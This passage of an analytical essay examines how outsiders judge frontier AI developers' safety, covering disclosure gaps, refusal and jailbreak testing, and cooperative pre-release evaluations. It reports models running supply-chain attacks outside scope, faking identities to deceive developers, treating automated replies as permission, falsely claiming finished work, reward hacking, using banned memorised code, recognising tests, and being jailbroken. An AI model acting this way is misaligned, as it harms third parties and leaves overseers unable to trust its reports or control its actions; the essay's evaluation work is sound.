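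The apple example also assumes that every buyer wants more apples. CLS Blue Sky Blog describes research in which unraveling can fail because the seller is uncertain what its audience prefers. This could well apply to account monitoring. An assessor concerned about bioweapons would like to hear that a company reads suspicious conversations closely, but a business customer with confidential data might switch to another provider. A developer that doesn't know which of them will read its disclosures may prefer to say little.

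Finally, the theory requires the audience to be suspicious of silence, and experiments suggest that people often aren't suspicious enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had senders decide whether to reveal private information to receivers. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. How much senders withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average.

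Readers of AI risk scores rarely get that kind of feedback, because they seldom find out whether an undisclosed mitigation existed. They are therefore likely to judge silent developers too generously. Developers who expect this have less reason to publish middling results, so the silent group will include some middling developers as well as bad ones. This makes silence weaker evidence of bad results than Grossman and Milgrom's argument implies, though still stronger than many readers assume.

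### How far silence should move an estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can be used to calculate how much a developer's silence about a mitigation should change the probability that it has one. If 100 of 200 hypothetical developers have a certain mitigation, the odds that any one of them has it are even before looking at any documents. This example assumes that developers without the mitigation say nothing about it.

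If 100 of 200 developers have a mitigation and 60% of those 100 publish it, the 140 silent developers include 40 that have it. The chance that a silent developer has the mitigation is therefore 29%. If only 20% publish it, 80 of the 180 silent developers have it, and the chance is 44%. The table also shows other publication rates, and its second column covers a mitigation so common that the assessor starts out 80% sure the developer has it.

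| Share of developers with the mitigation that publish it | Chance it exists despite silence, starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 80% |
| 20% | 44% | 76% |
| 60% | 29% | 62% |
| 90% | 9% | 29% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the top row, no developer publishes, so silence carries no information. The bottom row is the unraveling argument, in which every developer with something to show has published it. In the rows between, silence is always evidence against the developer, but at a publication rate of 20% it is very weak evidence.

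These probabilities also give a best guess for company A. If we start from even odds, a 60% publication rate means that A probably has about 1.4 of its five undisclosed mitigations, for an expected score of 54%, behind B. A 20% publication rate means it probably has about 2.2, for an expected score of 62%, ahead of B. So the ranking can depend on the publication rate, which isn't in either company's documents.

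The starting point matters just as much. If it is 80%, A comes out ahead of B at either of those publication rates. The fact that four of the five mitigations A has documented are present doesn't justify that figure, because A chose most of what the public can see. A company that published only its strongest points could produce the same record while lacking everything else.

The chance that a silent developer has the mitigation also depends a little on whether developers without it say so. If 20 of the 100 developers without it say so, 80 stay silent, and at a 60% publication rate the chance that a silent developer has the mitigation rises from 29% to 33%.

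Some developers publish more than others, so a blank is stronger evidence of a missing safeguard for some than for others. In the 2023 transparency index, BLOOMZ, an open model from the BigScience research collaboration, got full marks for disclosing its methods and basic facts about the model, but zero for risks and for mitigations. A group that publishes nearly everything else would probably have described its mitigations if it had any, so this blank belongs near the 90% row. Amazon's Titan Text scored zero for data, labour, computing power and methods, so another blank from Amazon would be much weaker evidence that a particular safeguard is missing.

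National habits also affect how much companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation so that they don't judge Chinese companies by assumptions from the United States and Europe, where companies rely more on voluntary self-governance and public documentation.

Outsiders can't measure the publication rate, because they would have to count the mitigations that companies have but don't publish. An assessor can and should argue about whether 20% or 60% is more plausible for a given safeguard, but the table's figures are precise only because they are calculated from assumed rates.

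### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that a developer with excellent security may have good reasons to publish little about it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) accepts that this also applies to models a company uses only in-house, but argues that information about mitigations, monitoring and stress tests would reassure outsiders and help experts find weaknesses.

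It also warns that developers may be reluctant to release stress-test results that point to inadequate safeguards. So careful and careless developers can both decline to publish and cite security as the reason. Commercial pressure also discourages disclosure. Good capability results help sell a model, while *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* notes that reporting risks could expose the company to lawsuits. Transparency scores from 2023 already fit this pattern, with developers averaging 62% for capabilities, 24% for risks and 26% for mitigations.

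Such gaps are hard to interpret. In the 2025 index, only four of the 13 companies covered, AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, both evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release. Some of the other nine may have done no evaluation, while others may have kept their results private or published them late. The finding therefore doesn't show that nine companies don't test for risk.

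The security argument justifies withholding only some information. Publishing the exact patterns that trigger an account review would help attackers avoid them, so almost any competent developer would withhold them, and an assessor should read almost nothing into their absence. An attacker would gain very little from learning that such reviews take place, or that an outside team has tested them and when. An assessor should therefore be more suspicious when a developer doesn't say whether anyone has ever tested its monitoring.

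Rivals' disclosures are another check on a company's reasons for silence. Of the 100 indicators in the 2023 transparency index, 82 were satisfied by at least one developer and 71 by several. If a competitor already publishes something without obvious harm, a company will find it harder to argue that it can't. A good reason to keep something from the public also does not by itself justify keeping it from everyone. Brundage and colleagues note that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors and penetration testers under controlled terms.

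### What public documents do establish

Public documents are good evidence of what a company has promised. Silence is close to conclusive only for public commitments, because these have to be public, whereas a company may have a monitoring system it hasn't disclosed. All twelve developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 0% on committing to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. A developer could still give one evaluator that guarantee in a private contract, which would protect the evaluator, but the public couldn't hold the developer to it.

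A company's promise to publish its test results also makes later silence easier to interpret. Missing results are ambiguous if the company never made that promise, but otherwise they are a broken commitment, as with the missing system card for Grok 4, whatever testing took place in private. Frameworks' scores for the transparency of evaluation results ranged from 0% to 77%. Anthropic scored highest because it named several recipients for its results and specified what each would get. OpenAI scored 64%. It committed to publishing the factors behind its decisions "for major deployments", but not to alerting anyone if a model reached its highest capability threshold.

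Documents also show what a company has claimed and whether anyone could prove it wrong. In the framework that SaferAI's researchers scored, Anthropic committed to notifying a relevant authority if a model needed stronger protection than the ASL-2 Standard, a defined level of protection. An outsider who learned that Anthropic had applied stronger protections could ask whether it had sent the notice. Google DeepMind was only "aiming" to inform authorities, and only if a model reached one of the company's critical capability levels and posed a "material risk to overall public safety". The company would presumably judge which risks were material, so it would be hard to show that it had broken its word.

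The same test applies to claims about results. A statement that a filter blocked a percentage of attacks is useful if the company also describes the attacks and gives the number of attempts and the model version. Brundage and colleagues find that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation or shows whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. No developer in the 2023 transparency index provided a third-party or externally reproducible assessment of how well its mitigations worked. By the 2025 edition, only IBM had released a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce.

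Contradictions are often the most informative part of the public record, because an assessor can establish them without knowing what goes on inside the company. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached agreed danger lines. It also found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. An assessor can't credit both sides of a contradiction, but can't tell from the contradiction alone which one reflects what the company does.

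Some contradictions can be found only if someone has kept the old version of a document. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs an AI Policy Watchtower that logs edits to companies' policies, including unannounced ones. *Silent Revision* (2026) measures the rate at which developers change their safety frameworks without disclosing the change. Here the silence is fully visible, because a reader can compare the old and new texts with the company's list of changes and see what the company left out.

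The omissions may be accidental. *Silent Revision* considers the possibility that people who write a change list record the edits they had in mind and overlook the others. The omitted edits would then be scattered, with no tendency to either weaken or strengthen a company's commitments. If the unannounced edits mostly weakened those commitments, carelessness would be a poor explanation.

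## What can outsiders learn by testing the public product?

In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released an open-weight model called GLM-5.2 and published no safety framework for it. Assessors therefore can't tell from documents whether the model has any protection against misuse, but with an account they can give it dangerous tasks and count the refusals. This black-box testing doesn't need the developer's permission, and the result doesn't depend on how well the developer describes its own work.

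SaferAI, which also scores companies' frameworks, tested GLM-5.2 through its public interface. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, which covered offensive cyber operations and dual-use biology (work that could serve either medicine or a weapon). The model was only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in capability. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos said that the most capable models are not the ones that pose the most risk.

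Because SaferAI used the public interface, its finding covers any filters on the service as well as the model's refusal training. Whatever protections were in place blocked none of these tasks. This result is much stronger evidence than a lack of public information about the protections.

SaferAI's result is still evidence only about the tasks it tested. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards block fewer sensitive biology questions than US models' safeguards do, which implies that they block some. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a dashboard that grades companies on other sets of harmful requests and on questions about whether a model wants power or survival. Z.ai scores 59.3, almost level with xAI at 59.6 and well ahead of Google at 50.9. Nobody would predict these scores from SaferAI's result. The choice of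 tasks probably explains much of the difference, and the choice of model version may explain some.

A tester who counts refusals of harmful requests should also count refusals of legitimate requests that look similar. Otherwise, a model that refuses everything would get the best possible score. Defenders often need the same skills as attackers, so their requests can look alike. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026.

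### How refusals hide capability

Outside testers in general face the difficulty SaferAI had with Opus 4.7. They may want to know both what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, but the better the safeguards on a public product work, the less testers learn about the model's capabilities.

Suppose a model refuses 90 of a benchmark's 100 tasks, attempts the other 10 and solves 6. Its score is 6% if the tester counts refusals as failures and 60% if the tester drops them. The 60% is based on only ten tasks, which are probably unrepresentative because the tasks that get past a filter tend to be those that look most innocent. Manski's method for missing data gives a range instead. The model can solve at least 6 tasks and at most 96, depending on what it would have done with the 90 it refused.

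The 6% is a reasonable estimate of how much help an unskilled user would get from the product, which is part of what an assessor needs to estimate residual risk. But it provides almost no information about how much the model could help someone who got around the safeguards or stole the weights.

Partial answers are harder to interpret than refusals, which a tester can at least count. If a product gives a vague or incomplete answer to a dangerous question, the tester can't easily tell whether the model could have given a fuller one.

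Counting refusals as failures also distorts comparisons between companies, because it makes the least protected model look more capable relative to its rivals than it is. SaferAI can't have based its cyber comparison with Opus 4.7 on a completed run of that benchmark, so it must have used other tests, other models or partial results.

This problem hardly arose for GLM-5.2. It refused nothing, so SaferAI could measure its capability about as well as if the safeguards had been off, and other testers got broadly similar results. CAISI rated it on par with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in overall capability, and with Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in cyber capability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) matched it to closed models four to seven months older, depending on the type of cyber task. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* places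 it in a similar range to GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but with lower reliability.

Z.ai claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But CAISI found that it scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a software benchmark that CAISI had written itself, so the model couldn't have seen the answers in training.

That precaution matters because memory can inflate a capability score, just as refusals can depress one. Irregular later tested the successor model, GLM-5.3, on finding flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that in about 80% of the successful runs whose transcripts the researchers examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. Sometimes the remembered code gave it an early clue, and sometimes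 it only supported a finding the model had already made, so the figure doesn't mean that 80% of the successes were false. In separate tests, the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even though Irregular had explicitly banned it.

A tester who read only the final answers would have missed all of this. Irregular therefore advises operators to monitor the model's reasoning as well as its answers. That is harder with a closed product, because developers often show users only a summary of the reasoning.

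### Measuring safeguards by attacking them

Counting refusals of plain requests shows how a product treats a user who doesn't try to get around its safeguards. To see how it treats a more determined user, testers need jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse.

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, launched a public ranking of AI models based on jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines security as the cost to an attacker of reliably jailbreaking a model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI searched four models in the same way for "universal" jailbreaks, each of which had to work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, and published the results in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

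| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

A grade based on frameworks could not have revealed a gap like this. The two failures prove that working attacks existed, whatever xAI and Google have written about their safeguards.

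FAR.AI's random search made 1,000 attempts on each model and found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If 0.3% of such attempts worked, the chance of 1,000 failures would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the true success rate for random attempts is probably below 0.3%. But that limit doesn't apply to attackers who choose their attempts well. On Grok, the random search found 63 universal jailbreaks, while an expert-guided search found 385 with half as many attempts. On Gemini, the numbers were 18 and 231. FAR.AI's experts also failed against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is reassuring, but they worked from techniques that were already public. FAR.AI describes its accompanying standard as a minimum and says that meeting it doesn't make a model secure.

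### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a broader comparison on 1 December 2026. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker has 17 benchmarks, on topics including cybersecurity, data protection, manipulative design, bias and wasteful use of computing. Much of it concerns how models behave as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

Rates of reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task, varied widely. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest of any model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were at 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 was at 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was at 62.8%. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst.

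One failure in 25 would be 4%, so the 0.8% presumably comes from running the scenarios repeatedly or giving partial marks. Repeated runs give a more precise rate for those 25 scenarios, but they don't make the scenarios more representative of real work.

Google did much better on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. Gray Swan's attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% of the time. They succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a 64.7% success rate against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. So a company can be near the top on one benchmark and near the bottom on another, though the two benchmarks tested different Google models.

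The measured success rate depends heavily on the limit of 15 attacks. If each attack succeeds or fails independently, a 2.3% success rate within 15 attacks implies about 0.16% per attack, and an attacker who made 100 would have about a 14% chance of succeeding at least once. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, so a short test will tend to overstate their strength.

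Gray Swan says that it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings, which addresses the most obvious conflict of interest, a company paying for its own evaluation. But Gray Swan also sells services to companies it ranks. Its *Latest News* lists Anthropic and OpenAI as users of its platform, and *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises tests that developers can run before release. Even if Gray Swan ranks models fairly, its customers may have practiced on similar tests, which could raise their scores without making their models equally resistant to other attacks.

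Nvidia helped develop 12 of the 17 benchmarks. Its model still came last on prompt injection, so there is no sign of favouritism in that result.

### Bare models and protected products

A bare model runs without the filters and monitoring of a commercial service but keeps any refusal training its developer gave it. The press reports results for bare models alongside results for products, although the two measure different things.

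| Test | What the testers ran | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI on GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.7 | The public interface | A product with its safeguards |
| Irregular on GLM-5.2, and its later test of GLM-5.3 | Copies of the published weights | A bare model |
| FAR.AI on four closed models | The models as deployed | A product with its safeguards |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker, closed models | Probably the developers' own services | A product, with at least some safeguards |
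| Frontier Hazard Tracker, open-weight models | Unstated in press accounts | Either |

The last row matters for anyone comparing open and closed models. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, says that a business hosting an open-weight model itself wants to know that the model has "reasonable alignment built in" by default. Testing the bare model suits that business, but the same test would understate the safety of the developer's hosted version if that version has a good filter. Comparing a bare open model with a filtered closed one doesn't show which company trained its model better.

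Once a model's weights are public, the main misuse concern is usually the model without the developer's added safeguards. SaferAI's and Irregular's tests lead to much the same conclusion. In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused nothing through the public interface. Irregular ran the released weights of GLM-5.3, and the model refused none of its 13 attack scenarios.

### What the tester's account can't show

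A company that hosts its own model can detect and ban attackers, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) points out, but black-box testers rarely learn much about how well it does this. If a tester sends hundreds of dangerous requests and keeps the account, the company may have no monitoring, its monitoring may be slow, or its staff may have recognised a research group and left it alone. If the company closes the account, the tester learns only that the company can catch someone who sends hundreds of dangerous requests in a row, which a patient attacker wouldn't do.

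If xAI would normally ban a user partway through the search for a jailbreak, a real attacker would also need time and new accounts. The jailbreak would then cost more than FAR.AI's figure of $58.

How much a late ban helps depends on the harm. A user who has received a dangerous recipe can keep it after losing the account, but a cyberattack that needs the model's help over several days is easier to interrupt. A test that ignores bans is therefore probably more misleading about long cyber operations than about single questions. It is also less misleading about prompt injection than about long cyber operations, because the person who planted the instructions on a web page doesn't need an account with the provider.

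Outsiders can't test internal models, the security of the weights, or versions that a company gives only to selected customers. In August 2026, soon after the press reported SaferAI's findings, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company planned to give selected security partners access while it tested and strengthened its controls. An ordinary user couldn't have checked those controls during that time.

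Irregular could test the model once the weights were out. It found no refusals, which suggests that Z.ai didn't use those two weeks to train the released model to turn down this kind of work. Z.ai may have improved the filters on its hosted service, which Irregular's test didn't cover.

The episode also shows how quickly test results go out of date. GLM-5.2 had completed none of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, but GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once. Closed products change too, often without a new name. A developer can patch a jailbreak the day after a tester reports it, or loosen a filter because customers complain. By December 2026, Gray Swan was testing newer models from all four companies in FAR.AI's July ranking. Outsiders can at least rerun a black-box test whenever they like, unlike a test that needs the developer's cooperation.

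### Is black-box access enough?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the best-known case against relying on this kind of testing in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They argue that testers who see only inputs and outputs learn how the system responds to the inputs they try, but have little basis for predicting how it will respond to others. These testers also can't study the parts of a system separately. When they find a failure, they can say little about its cause, which makes the failure harder to fix.

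Auditors with access to the model's internals can search for failures more efficiently than people testing only the public product can. They can also look for the mechanisms behind those failures and retrain the model to see whether a capability is merely suppressed. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have information about how the developer built and deployed the system, including the developer's own test results.

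The usual objection to deeper access is that it could leak valuable or dangerous information. Casper and colleagues reply that developers can let auditors run analyses remotely, without handing over the weights, or work in secure rooms on site, and can bind them with contracts.

A better defence of black-box testing is that most people who misuse a closed product also have only black-box access. If the question is whether a stranger with $300 can get Gemini 3.1 Pro to help with a weapon, FAR.AI's test is close to the real situation, and studying the model's internals might add little. An auditor with full access may find weaknesses that no ordinary user could exploit. When outsiders test the public product, the developer also can't choose a friendly tester or a convenient time.

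This defence is much stronger when safeguards fail a test than when they pass. Readers can accept that Grok 4.5's safeguards failed without seeing inside the model. To accept that Fable 5's safeguards are strong, they have to assume that real attackers won't be much better than FAR.AI's testers, which the test can't show. The defence also doesn't cover thieves who copy the weights or employees who use an internal version.

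## What do assessors learn when the developer cooperates?

A cooperating developer can give an assessor a version of its model that refuses less, switch off its filters, or answer questions about mitigations that customers can't test. OpenAI did the first two for outside testers before it released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The results below are from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during its development.

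| Assessor | What OpenAI provided | A main finding | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | A launch checkpoint and one with reduced refusals | The model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 1 of 10 attempts | The network lacked defensive tools |
| CAISI | The same two kinds of checkpoint | No broad increase in biological capabilities relevant to national security, compared with a helpful-only GPT-5 | The scenarios were hypothetical |
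| SecureBio | Two pre-release checkpoints, with biology filters off | The later checkpoint beat every human expert score on fixed questions | It refused often on one multi-step test |
| Apollo Research | One representative checkpoint | The model falsely claimed to have finished an impossible coding task in 29% of samples | It often remarked that it was in a test |

Switching off filters doesn't stop a model from refusing. The checkpoints SecureBio tested still had their refusal training, and on one test they refused so often that SecureBio could draw only limited conclusions. In its cyber work, CAISI got around this by using the launch version until it refused, then switching to the checkpoint with reduced refusals.

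Better access doesn't remove the uncertainty from small samples. On AISI's hardest set of short cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% within five attempts (margin of error ±12.9 points), and GPT-5.4 solved 71.4% (±19.8 points). Those figures are consistent with 19 and 15 tasks solved out of 21. The margins overlap, so the improvement is likely but not certain. The result on the simulated corporate attack, one success in ten attempts, is even less precise, since the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

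These results are also lower bounds. AISI capped each attempt at 50 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) on the short tasks and 100 million on the simulated networks, and performance was still improving at those limits. Testing without safeguards removes one reason for underestimating a model, but testers may still have given it too little time or poor tools.

By December 2026, the same kind of access had produced a much more worrying result. AISI and the security company SpecterOps had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of their target in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A Turkish news report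 on the same test, TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, gives 5 hours 18 minutes and $50, presumably for the fastest run.

AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the results describe what the models can do but don't show what a customer could get them to do. The results may overstate the models' capability, because no security team was watching the network, one of Windows' built-in protections was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. They may also understate it, because AISI thinks that a larger budget, better tools or a human steering the model could improve the results.

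### A bypass and an unverified fix

AISI also tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse, using harmful requests that OpenAI supplied. In six hours, its experts developed a universal jailbreak that got prohibited content for every request, including in longer sessions where the model worked as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI couldn't verify whether the final configuration worked.

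Six hours was not unusually fast. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government release from December 2025, reports that the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. Every system AISI had tested by then was vulnerable to some kind of bypass. Still, an attacker has to spend those six hours only once, because anyone who obtains a universal jailbreak can use it until the developer blocks it.

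OpenAI's description of its safeguards is fairly detailed, but no reader could have predicted this result from it. OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful cyber requests. One classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second model then blocks answers it classifies as too dangerous. OpenAI also reviews suspicious accounts and reserves some capabilities for verified users. An assessor scoring the documentation would give credit for all of these layers, yet AISI's experts got through the ones they tested.

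AISI probably didn't test all of OpenAI's mitigations. It was working with OpenAI's agreement, so its result is weak evidence about whether OpenAI would have noticed a real attacker and suspended the account within six hours.

OpenAI's evidence that the final safeguards work comes from separate campaigns by outside red-teamers. OpenAI reports that the launch configuration blocked every high-severity cyber jailbreak that those campaigns had found and verified. Blocking known attacks is a minimum requirement, and it doesn't show that the safeguards would stop an attacker who looks for a new method. OpenAI reports the campaigns separately from AISI's test, so it is unclear whether the blocked jailbreaks included AISI's.

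Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), a commentary by the journalist Shakeel Hashim, argues that the public has only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. This seems right about the repaired safeguards. Hashim accepts that they may be robust and that monitoring and account bans provide extra protection, but he objects that an expert outside body found a serious flaw and couldn't check the repair before the product went on sale. A few months later, FAR.AI failed to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is mildly encouraging but concerns a later model.

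AISI could have checked the repair without deeper access if it had been given a correctly configured copy of what customers were about to get, and time both to repeat its attack and to look for a new one.

The check AISI couldn't complete matters a great deal for residual risk, because it would have reduced the larger uncertainty, which is about how much harm the safeguards stop. AISI's capability tests helped with the inherent risk. In the invented example from earlier, an inherent risk of 50 to 200 units and safeguards that stop 50% to 99% of it left a residual risk of 0.5 to 100 units. If capability tests narrow the inherent risk to between 90 and 110 units, the residual risk could still be anywhere from 0.9 to 55 units. If testers instead learn nothing more about the inherent risk but establish that the final safeguards stop 90% to 95% of harm, the range shrinks to between 2.5 and 20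 units.

### GPT-6 Astra with its classifiers off

A developer can also let outsiders study whether a model does harm that nobody asked for. AISI tested this in GPT-6 Astra before its release and published the results in September 2026. It gave the model a security test inside a simulation and looked for attacks on software outside the test's scope. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's programs depend on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did.

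Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI then changed the instructions to explicitly restrict Astra to certain local systems, but it still sometimes completed an attack on targets on the simulated internet. It often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

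Someone who had read only OpenAI's documents would have expected Astra to do better than Sol. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI says Astra is better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding tool, Astra got roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

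Both results may be accurate. Routine coding gives a model little reason to attack anyone, whereas AISI drew on earlier incidents to look for a particular kind of failure. Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so Astra's greater ability may explain some of the gap between 29.2% and 6.3%. Ability can't be the whole explanation, though, because AISI found that Astra also engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models. OpenAI's general claim about staying in scope therefore needs to be qualified, and only an outside test showed this.

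The 29.2% is still not the risk from the released product, because AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are designed to block this kind of activity. The model kept its own training, so the test measured its behaviour with one mitigation missing. To estimate the residual risk, an assessor would also need to know how often customers give Astra work like this, how many of the attacks the classifiers stop, and what other controls, such as sandboxing (confining the model to an isolated environment), would catch.

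Even the ranking of the models could change. If the classifiers stopped 95% of attacks by both models, about 1.5% of Astra's runs and 0.3% of Sol's would still end in a completed attack. If they stopped 95% of Astra's attacks but only 70% of Sol's, Sol's rate would be 1.9%, slightly worse than Astra's. The 95% and 70% figures are invented. AISI's test didn't measure the real ones, because it didn't compare the same runs with the classifiers on and off.

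AISI had good reasons to leave the classifiers off. According to OpenAI, AISI disables them to measure a model's underlying capability. The result also applies directly if the classifiers fail. AISI warns that sandboxing and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

Testing a model with its safeguards off can be dangerous. In an earlier cyber evaluation that AISI ran 122 times across several models, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers off. The agents had live internet access, which made the test more realistic but also let them reach outsiders. A simulation like the one AISI used for Astra avoids that harm, but the model may notice that it is in one.

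### What METR learned from unpublished material

Model tests reveal little about how a company trains its models, monitors its staff's use of them, or checks its safety claims. METR has studied these subjects by reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, with access to unpublished material. The first two reports it reviewed covered sabotage risk, the risk that a model, acting on its own, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe.

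METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds for autonomy. METR also interviewed key employees and asked follow-up questions, including how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

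METR could tell whether the redacted passages in Anthropic's report contained trade secrets or embarrassing results, something readers of the public version can't do. It confirmed that the redactions were fairly small, that Anthropic had marked each one, and that the stated reasons for them were justified on balance. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was low. For Opus 4.1, its agreement depended on redacted information about how the model differed from Opus 4, so readers of the public version had less reason to accept that conclusion.

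METR's review also led Anthropic to change its report. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the final version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new. Anthropic had dealt with many of the dropped issues by revising its text or answering questions. A grader who works only from published documents can't get the developer to revise or clarify them before scoring.

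METR repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes five redacted passages. METR considers it reasonable to withhold all five, though it would have labelled one differently and thinks Anthropic could safely publish part of another. The redacted material had little influence on METR's conclusions, and Anthropic's private answers to more than two dozen questions appear to have influenced them more.

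Anthropic had scanned its training environments for signs that they reward seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them, and that staff had done a basic review of those by hand. This and other details led METR to downgrade an objection from significant to minor. METR also dropped an objection about Opus 4.6 refusing to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did, after Anthropic explained the cause.

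Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. In another answer, it told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

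The public report left these facts out entirely, without marking them as redacted, and METR says it didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave out each thing it had shared privately. METR's approval of the five redactions is therefore good evidence that those redactions were justified, but much weaker evidence that the public report was complete.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". But it had two major objections to Anthropic's argument. It thought the model might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests as tests, and it found little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Anthropic's main evidence for such a limit was a small survey of its own employees. METR was also uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals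 from Anthropic's assessment.

A capable outsider could probably have raised both major objections after reading the public report. METR's reassurance also came partly from public evidence, as it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been publicly available for weeks without a major incident. Private access was most useful for settling specific factual questions, but it didn't make a poorly supported argument convincing.

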